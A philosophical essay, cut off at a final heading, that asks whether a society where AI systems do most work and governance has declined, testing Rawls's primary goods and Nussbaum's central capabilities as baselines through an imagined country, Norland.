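# Capability lists and overlapping consensus as baselines for judging social decline under AI

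## What does it take to say that a society has declined and not merely changed?

Social decline is change for the worse in how the members of a society live. Anyone who says that a society has declined claims both that it has changed and that the change is a loss. Records and statistics can support the first claim. The second needs a baseline, which is a standard for judging whether a later state of society is better or worse than an earlier one. Philosophers have drawn up several lists that might serve as baselines, mostly while working on other problems, such as what a just state owes its citizens. The best known are John Rawls's list of primary goods and Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities. Other lists come from theories about what makes a life go well for the person living it.

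Choosing a baseline is hard even when only circumstances change, and AI may change people's values at the same time. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that human values are malleable, that only some changes in them are legitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. A generation that grows up with such systems may see no loss where its grandparents would have seen a large one. The grandchildren may have learned that the thing never mattered much, or they may have lost something without knowing it.

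### An imagined country

Norland is an imaginary country a few decades from now, where AI systems do most of the paid work, teach the children, advise adults on money, health and law, and run most of the administration, from tax assessments to road planning. Incomes are higher than a generation ago, people are healthier, and more of them say in surveys that they are satisfied with their lives. Norland still holds elections, and anyone may still appeal an official decision. But fewer people than before can reason through, contest or redirect the systems' decisions. When a family objects to a school placement, an AI adviser writes the appeal, an AI examiner rules on it, and nobody in the family could say afterwards what the argument was about.

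A retired Norlander who once sat on a town council thinks her country has declined. Her grandson, who has never wanted to sit on a council, sees her skill at arguing over a budget as being like horseshoeing, a skill people needed until something better came along. They could agree on every statistic about Norland and still disagree about whether it has declined, because they disagree about whether the ability to contest decisions can become obsolete, like horseshoeing, or is something people always need, like health.

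Norland resembles the milder outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), in which people stay prosperous but gradually lose influence as AI replaces their participation. Whether that outcome is a decline depends on the baseline.

### Why the past is not enough

To show that Norland has declined, the grandmother has to say what was good about the old arrangement. Pointing out that Norland used to be different is not enough, because every improvement is also a change, and she does not count her neighbors' better health as decline.

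A person's feeling that things used to be better is weak evidence of decline by itself. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) collected 177 survey questions, asked of about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019, about whether people's morals had changed. On 84 percent of the questions a majority saw decline, and the share who saw it hardly varied over those seventy years. Surveys from 59 other countries had similar results. The paper also examined 107 questions about present conduct, such as whether people had recently let a stranger go ahead of them in line. Across these questions and nearly 4.5 million answers, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variation on average. If honesty and kindness had been declining for decades, people should have reported less of them over time.

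One objection is that the meanings of words change, so people in 1942 and 2022 could both call the traffic in Los Angeles heavy while describing very different roads. Mastroianni and Gilbert reply that most of their questions concern specific acts, and that the meaning of "stranger" or "line" has not changed much. This is a good reply for everyday decency, but their data cover only that, and not whether citizens can follow and challenge their government's decisions, so the grandmother may still be right. She should be uneasy, though, that respondents saw decline in the years since their own birth and, on average, none in the decades before it.

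People also make the opposite mistake and overlook real decline. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive the state of nature around them. Their "baseline" is the condition a person takes as normal, which should not be the standard for judging decline. Older people had higher expectations on 55 of the 64 measures that showed a clear direction. In a study from Alaska, the share of people who thought that water had become worse or scarcer was more than 70 percent lower in the younger generations than in the older. The review counts the direction of effects but not their size, most of the samples consist of fishers, farmers and others in similar trades, and all of the evidence is environmental. It is a reasonable guess that people could also forget abilities that citizens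 once had.

People, then, can remember a decline that never happened or miss one that did. A short conversation can also change how they compare the past with the present. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to talk with either a language model trained only on text from before 1930 or a current one, and to predict its judgments on morally contested situations. Those who talked with the older model came away less inclined to think the past more moral than the present. The researchers caution that such a model does not establish what people in 1930 believed. Here the AI seems to have corrected an error. In Norland, AI systems do the teaching and supply most of what young people know about earlier times, and nothing guarantees that their influence will always make young people's beliefs about the past more accurate.

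### Why contentment is not enough

Surveys of satisfaction support the grandson's view. The classic reply comes from Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher who founded the capability approach. In *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, Sen (1983) used the example of a bicycle. A bicycle is a commodity, and one of its characteristics is transportation. It gives someone who can ride it the ability to move about, which may in turn give pleasure. Sen located the standard of living in the ability. Owning the bicycle is not enough, since a disabled owner may be unable to use it. Pleasure is also a poor measure, because a cheerful person may be happy despite being unable to get around. Similarly, a contented peasant does not have a higher standard of living than a grumbling rich man merely because he grumbles less.

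A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being healthy, cycling to work or taking part in politics. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* notes that someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the person fasting could have eaten. A legal right does not guarantee a real opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the case of a citizen who has every legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometers away and she has no means of getting there.

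The distinction clarifies the disagreement in Norland. The grandson never takes part in public decisions, but this describes only his functionings, and he may prefer to do other things. On Sen's view, what matters is whether he could take part if he chose to. His right of appeal may be one he cannot use in practice, like the vote of the woman without a car.

Sen counts feeling happy as a valuable functioning in its own right, so any fair account still has to include the greater happiness of Norland's citizens as a gain. But satisfaction cannot be the standard for everything else, partly because people may adapt to having little, and partly because the systems that changed Norland also helped to shape what its people want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models in practice, sets out criteria for telling distorted values from honest moral learning. By these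 criteria, a user who changes her mind has still learned if she reflected on the AI's perspective and feels that her new view authentically represents her values. That seems sensible for a single conversation, but it helps less with the grandson, who had AI teachers from the start and has no earlier view to compare with his present one.

The same suspicion applies to his grandmother. Kulveit and colleagues remark that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many cultures through most of history. Her attachment to contesting decisions also has a history, so she can't defend it by appealing to how strongly she feels, just as he can't defend his view by appealing to how easily he holds it.

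### Judging a society whose members disagree

If feelings cannot serve as the standard for judging Norland, the correct theory of the good life is hard to use instead, because people hold conflicting views of what is good and no one view has won out. Value pluralism here means this disagreement, though philosophers also use the term for a theory about goods themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, nearly everyone who works on how to justify political principles to people who disagree thinks that deep disagreement comes partly from human reason working normally under fairly good conditions, and not only from prejudice and self-interest. If so, better schooling will not end it.

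Many of these conflicts are between comprehensive doctrines, Rawls's term for religious, moral or philosophical views that cover much of life. A devout Norlander may think that power over public decisions matters little compared with the state of one's soul. A utilitarian, who judges everything by its effect on happiness, may find the surveys reassuring. The grandmother may believe that self-government is the best part of a human life. If she takes her baseline from that belief, the other two can reply that Norland has declined by her standards but not by theirs. She would do better with a thin baseline, one that assumes as little as possible about which way of life is best.

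*The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) offers a model of how people with very different views could accept a shared baseline. In an overlapping consensus, people agree on the same political principles, but each accepts them for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. A believer might support freedom of conscience because coerced faith is worthless, and an atheist because the state should not back any faith.

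### Three candidate baselines

Primary goods are Rawls's list of things that citizens need whatever their plans: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The list is appealing because it does not rank people's lives. A monk and a stockbroker can both use liberty, for example. Sen objects that two people with identical goods may be able to do very different things with them, as in the bicycle example.

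Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, which is the ability to form and examine one's own idea of a good life; affiliation with others; a relation to other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She argues that every society owes each citizen a threshold level of all ten, below which a person counts as deprived. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* calls the list "thick" but "vague", specific enough to support judgments across cultures but loose enough to let each person decide whether and how to use a capability. Sen declines to fix a list because he thinks the people concerned should settle it through public reasoning.

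An objective list theory holds that several things, typically including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. Such theories concern individual lives, so on this approach a society would decline when its members' lives came to contain less of these goods. The theories leave open what the state should do about them. The approach is attractive here because the list does not change when tastes do. But somebody has to write the list, and a person who rejects an entry may see in it only the author's taste.

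### Five tests

Any of these lists would have to meet five requirements to settle the argument between the grandmother and her grandson. These requirements follow from the ways simpler standards fail.

1. The baseline must not depend on present attitudes. Sen describes a related fault in British research that used the level of a state benefit as the poverty line. When the government helped the poor more generously, the line rose and so did the number of people below it; a cut in the benefit would have "reduced" poverty. The standard moved with the thing it was supposed to judge. If Norlanders stop caring whether they can contest decisions, a baseline built on what they care about will show no loss, although nothing in their situation has improved.

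2. The baseline must not simply be the past. In York, a survey of 1936 put 31 percent of the working class in poverty, and a survey of 1951 that kept the same standard found less than 3 percent. Sen accepts that the improvement was genuine, but he argues that many Britons still lacked what had by then become necessities. A frozen standard can overlook new kinds of deprivation, and it can also condemn the harmless disappearance of the farrier. Sen's way out is to hold the capability constant and let its requirements vary. To appear in public without shame took leather shoes in eighteenth-century England, and it took other things elsewhere. Contesting an official decision once took a letter and a free afternoon. In Norland it may take an AI adviser whose reasoning the citizen can question.

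3. People with different comprehensive doctrines must be able to accept the baseline, each for their own reasons. It need not already command everyone's assent. But the devout Norlander and the utilitarian should be able to recognize a loss under it as a loss, without first converting to the grandmother's view of life.

4. The baseline must be definite enough to give verdicts. "A society should let its people flourish" would win almost universal agreement and decide nothing. Communitarians, who hold that moral norms belong to particular communities, press this point against universal standards in general: as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their case, such standards are either too thin to be useful or substantive only because they hide premises that not everyone shares. The demand for definiteness does pull against the demand for wide acceptance, and a list that does well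 on one may do badly on the other. Some room remains, since a baseline can leave hard comparisons undecided and still settle the clearer ones.

5. The baseline must register the losses at issue. A standard made up of income, health and satisfaction would show only gains in Norland, because no part of it stands for the ability to reason through, contest or redirect a decision. Comparing Norlanders with one another would not help either. In the Dutch famine of 1944–45, Sen points out, hunger spread so widely that a purely relative measure of poverty could have missed it, and an ability that everyone loses together leaves nobody behind anybody else. To register a loss is not yet to condemn the society that suffers it. The grandson may still argue that the gains were worth the price, but he would have to admit that there was one.

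## Could Rawls's primary goods serve as the baseline?

Rawls drew up his list of primary goods to compare the citizens of a single society. He wanted to judge whether its main institutions, which he calls its basic structure, treat them fairly, so he needed a way to compare how well off they are. Happiness was unsuitable as the measure because people who disagree about how to live also disagree about what counts as a successful life. They might still agree to compare the means each person has. Whether we can also use the list to judge one period better than another depends partly on why it includes these goods, and Rawls gave two different explanations.

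### From rational plans to free citizens

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls begins with the individual's plan of life. A person's good consists in carrying out the most rational long-term plan open to them, meaning one they could not improve on after taking everything into account. Plans differ enormously, but Rawls supposes that nearly all of them go better with more liberty, opportunity and money. Primary goods are therefore things that a rational person wants whatever else they want. This looks like a psychological claim, and anyone could challenge it by finding enough people whose plans go no better with more money.

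Rawls later admitted that the book was ambiguous on this point. In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (Rawls, 1982) and *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (Rawls, 2001), he defines the goods as what people need as citizens, whatever they want. Citizens are free and equal people who can cooperate on fair terms over a complete life, and they have two moral powers. The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The second is a capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life. The list of goods rests on general facts about human needs and a moral ideal of the citizen. It could not come from a survey of people's actual aims, because there may be few aims that everyone shares.

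The later list has five items, and Rawls gives a reason for each:

1. Basic rights and liberties, such as freedom of thought, liberty of conscience and the right to take part in politics. Citizens need them to develop and use both moral powers.
2. Freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, against a background of diverse opportunities. People need these to pursue their aims and to change them.
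3. The powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility, which give scope to people's capacities for governing themselves and working with others.
4. Income and wealth, which are useful for almost any end.
5. The social bases of self-respect, meaning those features of institutions that normally support citizens' sense of their own worth. Public recognition that everyone has the same basic rights is one of them. The feeling of self-respect is not on the list.

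The change of foundation affects the argument in Norland. On the first account, the grandson can say that his plan of life has no use for public office, and if most Norlanders come to agree with him, there seems to be little reason to keep public office on the list. On the second account, whether it stays does not depend only on what he wants. Citizens need political liberties to judge whether laws and policies are just, and a person who cannot follow the reasons for a decision will struggle to judge it.

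### Adding up the goods

When some of the five primary goods rise and others fall, the list alone doesn't show whether a society has declined. Someone has to combine the goods into an index by deciding how much each one counts. The economist Kenneth Arrow, reviewing Rawls's book in 1973, thought that with more than one primary good this problem was in principle as hard as comparing people's happiness, the comparison that primary goods were supposed to replace.

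Whether an index of primary goods rises or falls can depend on how the goods are weighted. Suppose income and the powers of office in Norland both stood at 100 a generation ago, and income has since risen to 150 while the powers of office have fallen to 60. The index has risen to 105 if the two goods count equally, but has fallen to 96 if income counts for 40 percent and the powers of office for 60 percent.

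Rawls makes the problem smaller by ranking his principles of justice, so nobody has to work out how much income a liberty is worth. Equal basic liberties come first. Fair equality of opportunity comes next, which means that people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. The difference principle comes last and allows social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. A society may not trade a higher principle for a lower one. For example, Rawls says a government cannot deny political liberties to a group on the ground that the group might use them to block policies needed for economic growth.

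Authority and income still need weighing against each other, though only for the worst-off group. Rawls proposes to ask which combination a representative member of that group would rationally prefer, and he concedes that the answer relies on intuition. As a shortcut, he identifies social positions by income and wealth, assuming that people with more authority are generally better off in other respects too. This assumption fails in Norland, where people have grown richer while fewer of them have authority over anything, so an index of income alone would show only improvement. Rawls says that income alone presumably cannot decide between private-property democracy and democratic socialism, since that choice depends on how much offices and self-respect count. A choice between Norland and its past must also depend on how much these goods count.

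Ranking liberty first needs its own defense. Arrow noted that Rawls's original argument for it was an empirical judgment that people above a certain level of wealth would not give up liberty for more money. The grandson may be a counterexample. Rawls later based the ranking on citizens' interest in developing and using their moral powers, so the grandson's preferences no longer refute it. But this argument gives him a reason to accept the ranking only if he accepts the ideal of citizenship behind it.

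### Do the goods favor individualists?

Rawls's principles are the ones people would choose in an "original position", where a veil of ignorance keeps them from knowing their own place in society or their own view of the good. Since they don't know what they will want, they try to secure primary goods. In 1973 Thomas Nagel objected that this is less neutral than it seems. As Rawls summarizes him, primary goods are not equally valuable for all conceptions of the good, and the resulting society has a strong individualistic bias. Adina Schwartz raised a related objection the same year. According to Adrian Piper's *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Schwartz argued that choosing principles by a preference for more of these goods leads to a society built on a preference for more wealth, which a person who turned out to be a socialist could not accept.

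In a religious village that holds its property in common, higher private incomes and a wide choice of careers help a young member who wants to leave, but they may be a threat to those who want the village to last.

Piper points out that objections of this kind treat the people in the original position as continuing persons who later discover who they are and regret their choice. If the original position is only a device for setting out reasons, nobody actually made a choice they could later regret. This weakens Schwartz's case somewhat, but Nagel's main point still holds, because the goods may still help some plans more than others.

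Some of what Rawls says elsewhere softens the objection. Wealth need not be private, since the members of a sect share control of church property. Justice does not require endless growth either, and he allows for John Stuart Mill's stationary state, in which a just society stops accumulating capital. His main reply is that all institutions encourage some ways of life and discourage others. A religion that can survive only by controlling the state will disappear from a free society, and this is no injustice to its believers. Society would be unjustly biased if only individualistic ways of life could last, or if they so predominated that religious and communal associations could not flourish, and the conditions that led to this were unjust. Rawls agrees with Isaiah Berlin that there is "no social world without loss", and he thinks it too optimistic to suppose that only unworthy ways of life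 die out.

The reply is a strong defense of a theory of justice, but accepting it means conceding a good deal about decline. A worthy way of life can vanish from a society while every citizen still has a full share of primary goods, and the index would not change. Rawls's list can support the grandmother's complaint if she means that citizens now lack something they need, but not if she means that life on the town council was a fine one and nobody leads it any more.

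### Equal goods and unequal opportunities

Sen objects that people with the same primary goods can differ in what they are able to do with them. Imagine two Norlanders, Ana and Tomas, who have the same rights and an income of $30,000 each. Tomas uses a wheelchair and spends $5,000 a year on the wheelchair and adapted transport. Both would like to join a basketball league that costs $60, an example Lowry uses in *Sen's Capability Critique*. The hall has steps, and the other players don't want a wheelchair user on the team. Ana and Tomas are equally well off by an index of liberties and income, but only Ana can play.

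In her survey of the capability approach, Ingrid Robeyns distinguishes personal, environmental and social "conversion factors", which affect how far people can turn resources into real opportunities. Lowry applies the distinction to disability. Tomas's expenses are personal, the steps are environmental and the players' attitude is social. A grant of $5,000 would cover the expenses but would not get him up the steps. Arrow had made a similar point about a person with haemophilia who needed treatment costing about $4,000 a year. Adding health to the list would acknowledge the need, but we would then have to weigh health against wealth, and the index problem would return.

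Rawls treats illness and disability differently from expensive tastes. A man who is miserable without fine wine has no claim to extra income, because Rawls holds citizens responsible for adjusting their aims to the means they can expect. He offers several answers for illness and disability. The list of primary goods already takes basic capabilities into account, since it names what people need to exercise the two moral powers. Income and wealth can include public services such as health care. And the index measures expectations over a whole life, so two people can start with the same expectations and later receive very different amounts of care, depending on who falls ill. Rawls leaves aside people whose disabilities are so severe that they can never take part in social cooperation as he describes it. In a 1982 footnote, he went further and said that Sen's basic capabilities might be an essential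 complement to primary goods for special medical needs.

These replies would justify giving Tomas a wheelchair, but probably not the opportunity to play basketball. Lowry argues that Rawls can recognize the value of opportunities in work, school and politics, because citizens need them as citizens, but has no public basis for valuing opportunities that matter only for private life. Norlanders' loss is political, and Rawls's theory is better equipped to recognize political losses than private ones.

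Sen's objection also affects comparisons over time, because conversion factors can change for a whole population at once. The grandson has more money than his grandmother had at his age and the same right of appeal, but he may still have less chance of contesting a decision. As with the Dutch famine, comparing him with his neighbors would not reveal the loss.

### Putting capabilities in the goods' place

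If the problem with primary goods is that they are only means, one remedy is to replace them with Nussbaum's ten capabilities, as Brooks (2021) proposes in *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?*. Sen had wanted capabilities to take the place of primary goods in Rawls's theory but declined to fix a list. Nussbaum intended her list for a different role, as the object of an overlapping consensus.

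Rawls objected that capabilities in Sen's version of the capability approach are too indeterminate for the public to check and that they depend on a comprehensive doctrine. Brooks answers the first objection by pointing to Nussbaum's definite list and its thresholds, which resemble the minimum of primary goods that Rawls guarantees to everyone. On the second, Brooks argues that Rawls would have to show that capabilities are incompatible with some reasonable doctrine, not just that they assume more than primary goods do.

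Brooks's own criticism of Nussbaum weakens this second answer. Her capability of bodily integrity includes reproductive choice, which many Catholics reject, and her capability of play assumes that leisure is good, which Puritans denied. Brooks concludes that the list is too thick for an overlapping consensus. But Rawls hopes that his whole conception of justice, "with its account of primary goods", will win such a consensus, so a Catholic who objects to an item in one position has the same reason to object to it in the other. Brooks sensibly suggests stating the capabilities more thinly and leaving the disputed details to public argument, but this would help equally in either position.

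For Norland, using Nussbaum's list instead of primary goods has a clear advantage. The list includes control over one's political environment, so a loss of that control would count directly, and nobody would have to infer it from rights and offices.

### Norland on the five tests

Rawls's own list does well on the first test, independence from present attitudes. Rawls says that desires, however intense, "are not by themselves reasons in matters of justice". He does expect citizens to adapt their aims to their share of goods. The grandson has adapted to having no say, but the size of his share doesn't depend on whether he minds.

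The list need not be tied to the past either. Rawls says the basic liberties can be chosen by looking at which ones successful democracies have protected, or by working out which ones the moral powers require. Only the first method makes the baseline depend on history. Legislators fill in the details later to suit current conditions, so what a right of appeal requires can change with the technology.

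It is harder to predict whether people would accept the list of primary goods. The devout Norlander needs liberty of conscience whatever she thinks of politics, but she has reason to be wary of the rest of the list because of the neutrality objection.

The result on the remaining tests, definiteness and the ability to register the losses at issue, depends on which primary good one examines. Income has risen. The choice of occupations has probably narrowed, since AI systems do most of the paid work. Elections and appeals survive, so the basic liberties are formally intact. Public offices carry less power if officeholders mostly pass on a system's recommendations. The social bases of self-respect are a mixed case, because Norlanders still have equal rights and know it, but a family that cannot say what its own appeal argued has less reason for confidence in pursuing its aims.

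If the loss is only in the powers of office, a large enough rise in income might outweigh it. Rawls treats political influence differently. He distinguishes a liberty from its worth, meaning its usefulness to the person who has it, and guarantees the "fair value" of only the political liberties. This means that citizens with similar gifts and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy, whatever their class. The guarantee is part of his first principle, so if Norland has violated it, no increase in income can compensate.

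But fair value concerns how much political influence citizens have relative to one another. Lowry suggests that a government could check it by collecting data on voters, candidates and officials and seeing whether political success correlates with wealth, gender or race. Such a check might expose a few owners who direct Norland's AI systems. But if nobody directs the systems, citizens could all have equal influence that is close to zero, and the check would not detect a problem.

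Rawls's derivation of the primary goods offers a better standard than the comparison does. He says that the basic liberties make possible the "full and informed exercise" of the moral powers. Norlanders who cannot follow public decisions cannot exercise their sense of justice on them in an informed way, even if they are all equally unable to follow them. But Rawls gives liberty priority only under reasonably favorable conditions, which include a people having the skills needed to run a democracy. If Norlanders lost those skills altogether, the priority of liberty might no longer apply to them, and the standard would weaken as the decline went further.

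### From comparing citizens to comparing periods

Rawls intended primary goods only for questions of justice about the basic structure, and warned that they might not suit other comparisons. But his theory already compares whole schemes of cooperation as well as individuals. The difference principle ranks schemes by how well off the least advantaged are under each, and Rawls notes that the least advantaged need not be the same people in every scheme. For matters that affect everyone alike, he ranks institutions by how effectively they guarantee the conditions all citizens need to further their aims. One could treat Norland today and Norland a generation ago as two such schemes, and the comparison would then reveal a loss that everyone shared.

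However, Rawls is comparing alternative schemes for one society, with much the same technology and needs. Both change over several decades, so the same income or right may give people more or less than it used to. The weights are also a problem. In the numerical example, the index rises if income and office count equally but falls if office counts for 60 percent. The grandson might choose the first weighting and his grandmother the second. Lowry reports Sen's view that comparisons of well-being must use a single agreed valuation throughout, which two generations may not have. Rawls would derive the relative importance of the goods from the moral powers, which supports putting liberty first but doesn't determine how much weight office should have relative to income.

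A more modest comparison requires neither a price index nor a way to weigh income against office. For each period, one can ask whether an ordinary citizen could understand a public decision well enough to judge it, and could do something about it if she judged it unjust. Answering this still requires measuring what citizens can actually do, which Rawls had hoped a list of goods would make unnecessary.

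## Could Nussbaum's central capabilities serve as the baseline?

Nussbaum's list starts from what people can do, which an index of primary goods shows only indirectly. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) proposes comparing societies by what each person is able to do and to be. She considers each person separately, so a good average does not excuse a society that leaves some members able to do very little.

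Nussbaum's list sets out the minimum that a just society owes every citizen, which is a narrower purpose than judging whether a society has declined. She chooses not to assess a society's overall quality of life, even for comparisons, because that would require a complete account of what is valuable. (Her earlier paper, *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, also recommended the list for comparing quality of life.) On her later view, the list could show that more Norlanders have fallen below a decent minimum, but not that Norland has become a worse place to live overall.

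### Ten things people should be able to do

1. Life: reaching a normal old age instead of dying early.
2. Bodily health: staying healthy, with enough food and decent shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safe from assault at home and outside it, and making one's own sexual and reproductive choices.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using a mind that education has trained, and expressing oneself freely in politics, art and religion.
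5. Emotions: loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without fear stunting one's emotional growth.
6. Practical reason: working out one's own view of a good life and thinking critically about how to plan for it.
7. Affiliation: living with other people and caring about them, as someone whose worth is equal to theirs.
8. Other species: living in some relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying leisure.
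10. Control over one's environment: taking an effective part in political choices, holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

Practical reason, affiliation and control over one's environment matter most in Norland. Nussbaum gives practical reason and affiliation a special place because they shape how people have all the other capabilities. She says that people who eat well but have no part in planning their own diet and health are receiving the kind of care we give infants. Norlanders are healthier than their grandparents were. But if AI advisers decide what they eat and which treatments they take, and they could not plan these things themselves, then on Nussbaum's view their better health is a smaller gain than it appears from the statistics.

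Affiliation includes the ability to imagine another person's situation and the social bases of self-respect, which were also on Rawls's list. Nussbaum regards deliberation about public policy as a social activity that draws on people's relationships. When a family in Norland appeals a school placement, the family doesn't have to persuade anyone, and no official has to imagine what the placement means for them.

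Control over one's environment has a political and a material side. The political side requires that people can take part effectively in the choices that govern their lives, which takes more than a right to vote or appeal. The material side covers property and employment. Nussbaum adds that people should be able to use practical reason at work and have relationships of mutual recognition with other workers. A Norlander with a good income and no job has the property but lacks those relationships.

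### Abilities and the chance to use them

Nussbaum distinguishes basic, internal and combined capabilities. Basic capabilities are inborn powers that make later development possible, such as a baby's power to learn a language. Internal capabilities are abilities a person develops from these powers through schooling, practice and other people's care. A combined capability is an internal capability together with circumstances that let the person use it, and this is what a society owes its citizens. Someone who argues well about politics in a country that jails its critics has the internal capability but not the combined one.

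People can also be free to do something without being able to do it. According to Nussbaum, some Indian states let anyone take part in politics but do terribly at providing the education and health care that would enable poor people to do so. The poor in such a state have neither the internal nor the combined capability for political participation, although the state has done something right by opening politics to them.

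The grandson is in a similar position. He may appeal any decision and stand for any office, but he cannot follow the reasoning behind a tax rule well enough to object to it. His grandmother can still argue, but she may be no better off, because the systems now reach their decisions by reasoning that no citizen can inspect. Better schools would have helped him, and systems whose reasons people can check would help her. An index of rights and income would show no difference between them. Their problems are connected because, as Nussbaum points out, people usually acquire an internal capability by using it and may lose it when they have no chance to.

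The grandson might reply that his AI adviser supplies the ability he lacks. Nussbaum allows something like this for people with cognitive disabilities, whose surrogates may vote on their behalf and even supply part of the internal capability. But she allows it where people cannot develop enough ability to choose on their own, and the grandson could have learned to follow a tax rule. If his adviser counts as a surrogate, a whole healthy population is in the position of people who need a guardian, which is roughly his grandmother's complaint.

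### A minimum for each capability

Nussbaum's thresholds are ample, but only some of them require equality. Adequate housing is enough, for example, because dignity doesn't require identical houses. But voting rights must be equal, because a law that gave women half as many votes as men would insult them, however much influence those votes carried.

A surplus of one capability cannot make up for a shortfall in another, because the ten differ in kind and each matters for its own sake. A citizen whose government violates her religious freedom has a claim against it even if she is comfortable, well fed and otherwise secure. Nussbaum's fullest example concerns poor parents in India who keep their children out of school because the family needs their wages. She argues that the family should not have to choose, and that someone suffers a wrong whichever they choose, whether or not the wages are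 worth the lost schooling. The state of Kerala resolved the conflict by offering flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the children's wages.

The importance of a capability also does not depend on what people would pay for it. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum observes that some motorcyclists would pay a good deal to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. She still counts voting as a basic entitlement and riding without a helmet as a trivial freedom. The grandson's indifference to public decisions therefore has no bearing on whether he has lost something.

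This changes how we would judge the earlier example of rising income and shrinking powers of office. Suppose an ordinary Norlander's control over public decisions has fallen from 100 to 60. Nussbaum would not average that figure with income. If the threshold for political control is 80, Norlanders have fallen below it, and no rise in income can change that. If the threshold is 50, they are still above it. Nussbaum's approach replaces the decision Rawls's index required, about how much each good counts, with a decision about where the threshold lies.

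### Dignity and human nature

Nussbaum relies mainly on the idea of a life worthy of human dignity to answer a skeptic who suspects that her ten capabilities are simply the ones a liberal American professor prizes. To test a candidate for the list, one imagines a life without it and asks whether that life would be worthy of a human being. Being able to whistle "Yankee Doodle" while standing on one's head does not belong on the list, because a life without that ability could still be worthy of a human being.

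Nussbaum concedes that the idea of dignity is unclear and that people could use it alone to support almost anything, so she wants arguments that connect a proposed entitlement with others. For centuries, few people understood that a wife's right to refuse sex was a crucial part of bodily integrity. The argument for that right shows how a woman's safety at home affects her health and her equality as a citizen and worker. Play is on the list partly because of a similar argument, that women who come home from a job to do all the housework have little time left for friends or politics. Nussbaum judges these arguments by their quality rather than by how many people accept them, so the list does not depend on present attitudes.

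Judging by dignity also gives different results from judging by satisfaction. Many children with severe cognitive disabilities could be content without much schooling. The American court cases that opened public schools to them relied at crucial points on the idea that their dignity required developing their powers of mind. By that reasoning, the Norlanders' contentment doesn't settle whether their own powers need developing.

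Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, objects that dignity in its modern sense already includes the equal moral status of all human beings. Equal liberties, non-discrimination and democracy follow easily from that premise, but they rest on a moral belief Nussbaum shares with other liberals rather than on any discovery about what makes a human life good. Katzer does not reject the premise, but complains that the capability approach offers no argument for it to someone who doubts it.

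I think the objection is sound, and it creates a particular difficulty for the grandmother.

 

Equality explains why no citizen should have more power than another. But in Norland every citizen may have lost the same amount of control, and nobody has gained power over anyone else. To object to that loss, she needs the part of Nussbaum's idea that links dignity with active striving and favors policies that support people's agency over those that treat them as passive recipients. Her grandson can accept that all Norlanders are equals and still doubt that part.

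Nussbaum's older method came from Aristotle. She asked what a being must have for us to recognize its life as human, and looked for answers in the myths and stories of many cultures. An obvious difficulty is that cruelty is as recognizably human as laughter. Nussbaum replies that her inquiry is ethical from the start and does not derive values from human nature. Nobody would call a child stunted because its capacity for cruelty never developed. This is a fair reply, but it means that being recognizably human is not enough to put something on the list.

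Katzer also tests the method on particular capabilities. It works tolerably well for practical reason and affiliation, since we would struggle to recognize beings as human if they could not make reasoned choices or had no need of company. It fails for political control, the capability the grandmother cares about most, because a slave in ancient Rome might have had none and was plainly human. Reflection on what is human also sets thresholds too low, because people survive under dictatorships. Stories set higher thresholds, but the stories conflict with one another. Some old tales compare society to a body in which each member has a proper place by birth, and Nietzsche admired individuals with mastery over others. To get Nussbaum's list from the world's literature, one would have to choose the literature with the list in mind.

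### What anyone who acts must want

The moral philosopher Alan Gewirth offered a stricter argument, which aims at conclusions that nobody can deny without self-contradiction. Suppose the grandson sets out to restore an old boat. By acting, he shows that he thinks this is worth doing, so he must value whatever he needs to do it. Some of his needs are specific to boats, but he would need others for any purpose, such as being alive, reasonably healthy and in control of what he does. Gewirth calls these freedom and well-being. Since the grandson cannot do without them, he must hold that other people should not take them away, and Gewirth concludes that he must claim a right to them. His only ground for the claim is that he acts for purposes. Everyone else who does so has the same ground, so he must grant them the same right.

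This would give a clear rule for what belongs on the list. A capability belongs if people need it in order to act, and the more they need it, the higher it ranks. Life would come before play, and cruelty would be left out. But the step from needing something to having a right to it is doubtful. The grandson can want everyone to leave his freedom alone without believing that they owe him this.

A list that rests on agency is also likely to be shorter than Nussbaum's. The philosopher Rutger Claassen bases his capability theory on what he calls navigational agency, and Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* objects that he gives up too much of what made the approach appealing. In Norland, an argument from agency would protect the grandson's ability to plan his life and carry out his plans, but it would protect his control over public decisions mainly as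 a safeguard, because a government that nobody can resist could take his freedom away. If he had another reliable safeguard, he might not need much political control.

### Sen against a fixed list

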